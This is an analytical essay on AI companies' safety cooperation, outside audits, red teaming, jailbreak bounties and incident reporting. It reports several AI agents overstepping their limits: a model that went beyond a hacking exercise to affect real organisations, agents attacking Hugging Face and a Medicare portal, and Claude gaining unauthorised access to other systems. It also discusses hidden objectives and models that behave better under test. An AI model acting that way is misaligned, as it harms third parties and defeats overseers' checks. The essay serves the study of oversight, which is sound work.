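In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined four OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes the results as mixed. In its published results, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

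The exercise also fit the paper's advice well, since each company let a rival look for faults in its models and publish them. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay a launch. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The 2019 paper recommended this kind of cooperation between companies that remain in conflict over other matters.

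In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss and published the company's figures. Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and released Anthropic's figures "in kind". This looks like the start of the upward spiral of trust that the paper described. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close has more reason to hurry. Sharing information about progress could therefore intensify the race, even though openness about safety measures should build trust.

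#### Rewards and penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu reported that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start".

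A promise with no penalty for breaking it barely changes c, the reward for defecting. Amodei believes reputation can supply some of the missing incentive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. The mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an interest in promoting Anthropic's reputation.

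### Clauses that respond to rivals

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if other developers' are weaker. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

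Anthropic included a similar provision in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it made a larger change, dropping its pledge to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It instead promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

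There is a reasonable case for these clauses. A company that holds back alone may lose its place to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. In the 2019 formula, the right to relax safeguards raises b, the value of cooperating when a rival defects, so a company may be more willing to make a promise. The threat of retaliation can also discourage rivals from defecting.

But when one company relaxes its safeguards in response to another, the public bears much of the added risk, and the original offender may hardly suffer. If every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival limits this danger, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

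Anthropic has also made commitments that do not depend on what its rivals do. In September 2026, for example, Amodei announced that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Askell and colleagues cited the promise as an example of how a company might prevent a dangerous contest between close competitors. If the leading developer believed the promise, it would have less reason to neglect safety as it neared AGI.

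OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise in its Charter. It could have had reason to in March 2025, when Anthropic told the US government that it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, within the Charter's two years. But OpenAI alone decides whether a project qualifies, and it may not have believed the forecast or considered Anthropic's plans safe enough. Basu reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was still launching new products and seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

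A deeper flaw is that the promise applies only when a rival is about to build AGI before OpenAI. If the two are level, OpenAI can expect to win and has no duty to stop. But Armstrong and his co-authors expected companies to take the greatest risks when the race is close.

OpenAI came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and, according to press reports, approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days. The approach followed a crisis over who should run OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would help a rival that was ahead.

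### Agreeing to slow down

In 2019, Askell and colleagues made clear that cooperation meant maintaining a standard of safety while competing on research as hard as before. They wrote that joint projects would have to comply with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding against their customers.

Amodei went further in September 2026 and proposed slowing the improvement of AI itself. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Trent's critical blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him within hours.

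By 21 September, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at their subscribers' expense (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse".

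Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would protect whichever companies were already ahead. But it could still be good for the public. Competition normally benefits customers, but the 2019 paper had explained why it can fail when much of the harm falls on other people. Sincere and cynical companies would ask for the same exemption, which makes their motives hard to tell apart.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already allow genuine safety agreements. It probably can allow narrow ones, such as a common test before release, since companies in many industries set technical standards together. A joint limit on how fast products improve is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would adopt limits individually. This might carry less legal risk than a contract,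 although courts can sometimes infer an agreement from parallel behaviour.

Even a lawful agreement between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international deal was probably necessary. The 2019 paper dealt only with companies and left states to future research.

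### Is it really a race, and did OpenAI make it worse?

Some researchers object to describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety, whether or not a race was under way. The 2019 paper partly accepts this, since it advises against needlessly adversarial language. But it also gave companies a respectable way to explain neglecting safety, by saying that their rivals would do so anyway.

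Katja Grace raised a different objection in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). If a careless winner would be destroyed along with everyone else, a company that understood this would have no reason to race. In the formula, c would be low and cooperation would be easy. The usual reply is that a company may accept that AI is dangerous and still believe it would handle the danger better than its competitors. Several companies can believe this at once and therefore race, even though they all fear the result.

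Critics have also accused OpenAI of speeding up the contest that its own researchers had warned about. After ChatGPT became popular, Google treated it as an emergency and hurried to release a chatbot of its own. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that criticised the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused. It praised Anthropic for having delayed Claude. (Toner had commented on a draft of the 2019 paper.)

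In its system card for GPT-4, a safety document from March 2023, OpenAI warned that racing between AI companies could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety work before the launch. It had also asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the field. Their recommendations included waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

Altman's defence, in a February 2023 essay, was that society would adapt better if powerful AI arrived gradually, starting soon, than if it arrived suddenly later. OpenAI could also point out that Google already had a capable chatbot and would probably have released it eventually. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither explains why the release had to start such a rush. Anthropic faces the same charge, and Amodei accepted part of it. He wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better practices,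 but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### How much of this came from the paper?

The documented links between the paper and the companies' later cooperation are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI justified their work on cryptography as best practice in that field, where people trust systems that have survived attempts to break them, and did not cite any theory of cooperation. The White House obtained the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord, and the British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, so officials did much to bring the companies together in these cases.

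The people involved are stronger evidence of the paper's influence. Askell later joined Anthropic, and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's summary of the paper, co-founded the company. Anthropic therefore had people who knew the argument well when it took part in the 2025 tests, although Brundage had left OpenAI by then. Amodei's "race to the top" is also an obvious reversal of the paper's "race to the bottom", though economists had used the paper's phrase for decades.

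The idea that a race could compromise safety had plenty of other sources. OpenAI's Charter had warned of a race without time for safety a year before the paper, and Armstrong and his co-authors had modelled such a race even earlier. On 20 June 2019, three weeks before OpenAI published its summary, the Foresight Institute held a meeting in San Francisco on cooperation in developing AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues quoted Hassabis's fear of a "harmful race to the finish" in which companies cut corners on safety. The heads of the leading laboratories knew about the problem independently of the 2019 paper.

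The paper might still have influenced how companies tried to solve the cooperation problem, but the agreements since then do not use its five factors or anything else distinctive to it. Its most specific advice was that companies should give others ways to check their behaviour. OpenAI returned to how companies could do this nine months later, in a much longer report.

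## Which outside checks did the verifiable-claims report propose, and which exist now?

In an April 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues recommended ten ways to make AI companies' claims easier to check. Four of them concerned institutions: third-party audits, red teaming, bounties for finding flaws, and the sharing of incidents. All four existed in some form by late 2026. Red teaming and incident reporting are the most developed and are now partly required by law. Outside assessors have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, although the companies choose them and can remove evidence from their reports. Most of these practices originated before the 2020 report, but two of its authors later founded organisations that audit AI companies or set standards for auditing them.

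### From ethics principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles. Brundage and colleagues objected that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own, because the principles were vague and the relevant information was private. They compared AI companies with aircraft manufacturers, whose passengers rely on inspections, laws and institutions rather than on the maker's advertised commitment to safety. Competitors have the same difficulty. According to the 2019 cooperation paper, a company needs some confidence that its rivals are not neglecting safety, and promises that nobody can check provide very little.

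*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which had 35 participants from universities, companies and civil society. The subject was at first trust in AI generally, but it narrowed during writing, partly because reviewers thought the draft strayed beyond its writers' expertise. The report acknowledges that fewer than a third of the participants were women, and that women of colour were under-represented relative to the number who had worked on the subject. This was a loss, since Black women had carried out some of the best-known audits of AI.

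A verifiable claim, as the authors defined it, is a falsifiable statement about an AI system or its development that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It does not have to be provable. "Our model is safe" is not a verifiable claim, because nobody has said what would count against it. A company could replace it with narrower claims, such as these invented ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
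|---|---|---|
| The model helps with fewer than one in 1,000 requests to plan a fraud | Results on a large set of such requests | Anyone who can use the model |
| Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Access records, and a red team's attempt to steal the weights | An auditor inside the company |
| Software monitors all internal use of the model, and staff investigate every alert | Lists of systems, alert records, and a sample of activity that raised no alert | An auditor inside the company |

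*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* borrows a method for organising such claims from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. An engineer states a claim, then gives the evidence and the argument connecting them. In the fraud example, the evidence is the test results and the argument is that the test requests resemble those of real criminals. A critic can accept the results but reject the argument.

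The amount of evidence matters too. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent requests for help with fraud and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.999^3000), so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a popular service that received 10 million such requests could still help with almost 10,000 frauds. The calculation also does not hold if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

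AI companies now make some of their safety arguments in this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims, so a reader can reject one step without having to dispute the whole case. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, supported by four sub-claims, is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

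The 2020 report proposed ten mechanisms: third-party audits, red teaming, bounties, incident sharing, audit trails, interpretability research, privacy-preserving machine learning, secure hardware, precise measurement of compute, and computing power for academics.

### Third-party auditing

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information private, including trade secrets, personal data and details that would help attackers, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues thought an independent auditor could resolve this conflict by examining the private information and reporting publicly whether the company's claims were accurate.

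The verifiable-claims report recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to study how to conduct outside audits and who should pay for them. It described several possible arrangements, from a government-backed body with the power to punish companies to an internal audit with published results. It also discussed a "regulatory market", an idea that two of its co-authors, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, had developed earlier. In such a market, a government sets the safety level an industry must reach, and private organisations compete to provide the detailed oversight.

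#### Audits without an invitation

Other researchers were already auditing AI products without asking the companies. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

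Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and published the results in 2019. The three companies in the original audit had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, misjudged 31.4% and 22.5% of those women. This suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies to improve, though five companies are a small sample and nobody had measured the other two before.

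Brundage and colleagues cited work from this tradition, including a paper by Raji, Andrew Smart and others on audits by a company's own staff. Uninvited audits are more independent because the company cannot choose the auditor or edit the findings. But they work only for products that outsiders can use. Buolamwini and Gebru's tests with photographs could not have shown how well a company supervised an unreleased model.

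#### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had long depended on the information companies chose to share. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from the company, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

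Testing a finished model also misses much of the danger, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company supervises that use. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, cited an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch.

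In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it called "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them share their reasoning. Brundage and colleagues had made almost the same case for auditors six years earlier.

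#### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the organisations' announcements and OpenAI's, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
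|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a test of its monitoring would follow | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
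| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The assessors have published unusually full accounts of their limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it judged its access "not comparable" to an employee's. But it accepts no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

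Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

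Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point assessors to problems that nobody has written down. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded assessments and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but agreed that it did not meet the promise.

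#### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic depend heavily on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked before the embedded team arrived and had only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

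Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

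So an outside reviewer can test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and can notice when the public version looks better than the private one. But a reviewer who works from a company's document cannot discover what the company left out or never knew. Agreement about July's models is also weak evidence about later ones. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

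METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than twofold in its public report of August, but was less certain in the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

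The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This meant that METR could verify Anthropic's claim, but everyone else had to decide whether to believe METR. If METR is independent, that is still better than having to believe Anthropic.

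#### Who chooses the auditor?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An auditor that can lose its access this way has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody threatens it.

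Commercial ties can also be a problem. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had declined. He thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

METR's record is the best reply. It concluded in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic went on to give METR more access. METR has also worked with several companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it examine their most capable internal models. There is also a shortage of alternatives, since few people outside the companies know how to assess such systems. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face,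 who had led OpenAI's GPT-2 report, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. (Hugging Face was itself in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.)

Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law requires the audit, auditors need a licence, and investors can sue them for negligence. METR's good conduct so far cannot replace those protections, because Anthropic could invite a more agreeable evaluator next year. Brundage and colleagues discussed licensing in 2020 but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. They also wrote that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it.

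Brundage has since tried to establish AI auditing as a profession. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops standards for auditing AI companies but does not plan to conduct audits itself. Its founding paper proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that was already common, and the highest would be rigorous enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

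A legal requirement would not be enough without enforcement. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers several months later found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but nobody could tell which, because the law let employers decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

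### Red teaming

Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI companies run red-team exercises and share their methods. Developers often fail to foresee how their systems could go wrong, and the report's team thought that people who had not built a system would find it easier to think like an attacker. They also suggested a community of AI red-teamers from many organisations, so that smaller companies could afford good attackers and everyone could learn from the same mistakes. They warned that if the red-teamers all used similar techniques, companies might feel safer than they were.

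Red teaming came from the armed forces and computer security. Some companies already had red teams for AI, and the practice spread quickly after 2020. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That August, about 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to make models from eight companies misbehave, in an event supported by the White House. The event was close to the shared exercise that Brundage and colleagues had imagined, although most participants had less than an hour with the models.

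Governments then began to regulate red teaming. Biden's executive order, since revoked, covered the sharing of red-team results, and the EU AI Act requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing. Neither defined how much testing is enough, so two companies could comply with very different amounts of effort.

More capable models have made red-teaming exercises hazardous, a problem that the 2020 report's section on them does not mention. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

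### Bounties for bias and safety

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. In 2020 nobody had a comparable incentive to look for bias or unsafe behaviour in AI, and people who found it usually complained on social media or to journalists. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers experiment with bounties. One of them, JB Rubinovitz, had already proposed bounties for bias. They foresaw difficulties in setting prices and in deciding what to do about flaws that nobody could fix. They argued that a bounty might be worthwhile even for such a flaw, because the company could at least warn its users.

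Twitter held the first prominent contest in August 2021. It published the program that chose how to crop users' photographs and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of harm. Twitter described the contest as an adaptation of security bounties. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by using another AI system to alter portraits slightly and checking which versions the program ranked higher. It ranked faces higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter laid off most of the team responsible in November 2022, and the contest did not become a regular event.

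Later bounty schemes have mostly paid for security flaws and jailbreaks instead. When OpenAI opened a bounty programme in April 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, because these are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix. Companies then began paying for a narrower kind of problem, "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of dangerous questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in 2024 and paid four people a total of $55,000 after a public challenge in early 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological weapons.

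A universal jailbreak suits a bounty because both sides can agree on whether the attacker has succeeded. Bounties are unsuitable for bias because people disagree about how serious a case is and almost any large model will produce some. As a result, bounties have changed more than the other three institutional proposals. Companies adopted them mainly to test existing safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues also wanted outsiders to report problems the companies had not thought of.

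### Sharing incidents

Brundage and colleagues recommended that companies publish more about incidents, meaning unexpected or undesired behaviour that did harm or could have done. They expected companies to stay quiet because a company that admits to a failure suffers the embarrassment alone, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. They suggested that a neutral organisation collect confidential reports and remove the names. Computer security and the nuclear industry already had reporting systems, and Microsoft had published an analysis of its chatbot Tay, which users had taught to post racist messages.

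The Partnership on AI was then building the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public later in 2020 and has since passed 1,000 entries. The database is useful for finding patterns, but its editors work mainly from press reports, so it leaves out what companies knew but journalists didn't notice.

Newer laws address that gap. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymous summaries from 2027. This arrangement is much like the one the 2020 report proposed. However, California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also qualify. The New York and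 EU laws also require reporting.

Companies have recently disclosed much more than these laws require. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. But disclosure can still come late. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September.

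Even a willing company can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search had missed some records. It found a fourth incident in those records in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, using software to select 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious.

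Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, because METR was going to look. Published findings cannot show this benefit of auditing. The episode also shows, as Brundage and colleagues had recognised, that a company's list of incidents is no evidence that the list is complete. In the British test, by contrast, the outside tester published its own account 11 weeks before Anthropic's analysis, so the public did not depend on the developer to disclose what had happened.

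### The report's part in these developments

The 2020 report's clearest documented link is to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, an article that Avin, Brundage and ten others published in the journal Science in December 2021. The article openly draws its mechanisms from the report and presents them as a way for trustworthy developers to earn trust and for users, employees and investors to recognise untrustworthy ones. It brought the proposals to a wider scientific audience, but since it had the same lead authors as the report, it is better evidence that they kept pursuing the proposals than that the proposals influenced others.

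When OpenAI announced the report, it wrote that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. It did adopt some, but six years passed before it admitted embedded assessors. Altman committed to doing so days after a competitor's promise had put pressure on OpenAI. He and Amodei had both recently seen how much alarm the Hugging Face attack caused.

The later careers of the report's authors are stronger evidence of its influence on auditing than on anything else it proposed. Two of them founded the organisations that have done most to develop audits of advanced AI. Brundage founded AVERI, and Beth Barnes, listed in the 2020 report as Elizabeth Barnes of OpenAI, founded METR and co-wrote its October review. The report may not have given Barnes the idea, though. She was far down a list of 59 names, and METR grew out of research on whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, which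 needed access to companies' models anyway.

Most of these checks could have come from sources other than the report. Security engineers, whom Twitter credited for its contest, would have brought red teams and bounties to AI without encouragement from policy researchers. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji had shown what audits could achieve before the report appeared. Amodei, quoted in Gyges's article, gave the government supervisors placed inside banks as his precedent for embedded evaluators. The division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence came from older industries, and by 2024 other researchers had urged AI companies to adopt it.

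The report's influence is therefore most plausible in auditing, where its authors kept working on the details it had left to a task force: how much access an auditor needs, what a company may conceal, and how strong a conclusion the evidence can support. Its influence is weakest in red teaming, which was already spreading through the industry when the report recommended it.

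## What became of the report's software and hardware proposals?

By December 2026, chip makers had built the kind of security features for AI chips that Brundage and colleagues had called for in 2020. The EU had passed a law requiring logs from high-risk AI systems, but the requirement had not yet taken effect. Several governments were paying for university computing on a small scale. Interpretability research had grown, but outside auditors rarely used its tools. Leading companies still did not publish detailed accounts of the compute used for their models. Most of these ideas predated the report. Its clearest successor is research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

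### Audit trails

An audit trail is a log of the steps in building or running a system. Brundage and colleagues compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, an investigator could use the log to check the maker's claim that the car had detected the person and braked. The 2020 report recommended that standards bodies work with universities and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI, and publish them free of charge.

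The EU AI Act now contains a similar duty. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists the required contents of the logs only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

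The Act's logging duty is narrower than the 2020 proposal, which could have covered every step from defining the problem to the training runs. The Act deals with development mainly through separate documentation. The logging duty also depends on a system's purpose, so it usually doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The technical standards are late too. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither the international logging standard nor its European counterpart was final. The German standards body DIN (2025) sells a draft of the international standard from €105.20,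 the kind of charge Brundage and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

Even a complete log is useful only if someone searches it properly, as Anthropic's overlooked fourth incident showed.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, often by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It could help an auditor test claims that questioning the model alone may not settle, such as the claim that it has no hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI companies and funders support this research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing. They warned that a clear but wrong explanation would create unjustified trust.

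Researchers now test the tools in "auditing games", in which they give a model a secret flaw and see whether an auditor can find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. However, the training data might explain the first team's success.

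Later results are less encouraging. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated models with hidden behaviours. Tools that examined activations did worse than the best tools that worked only by questioning the model, though on one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group to audit, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools, including some of both kinds, than with ordinary conversation.

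Questioning works well partly because models often explain themselves truthfully. *Pando* (2026) compared models that gave truthful explanations, misleading ones or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning worked at least as well as any method of looking inside the model. When they were missing or misleading, it helped to calculate how strongly each part of the input affected the answer. This case matters more to an auditor, because a model with a hidden objective might well give misleading explanations.

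The benefit also depends on the type of flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested an agent on planted biases, three internal tools all helped it find racial biases, but one of them made it worse at finding age biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether the tools would help as much with behaviour that nobody had planted.

Goyal and colleagues found that internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit for detecting lies by language models. Extra queries and a larger auditing program helped more than internal access did for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. If a company refuses internal access, an auditor might therefore sometimes negotiate for more queries instead.

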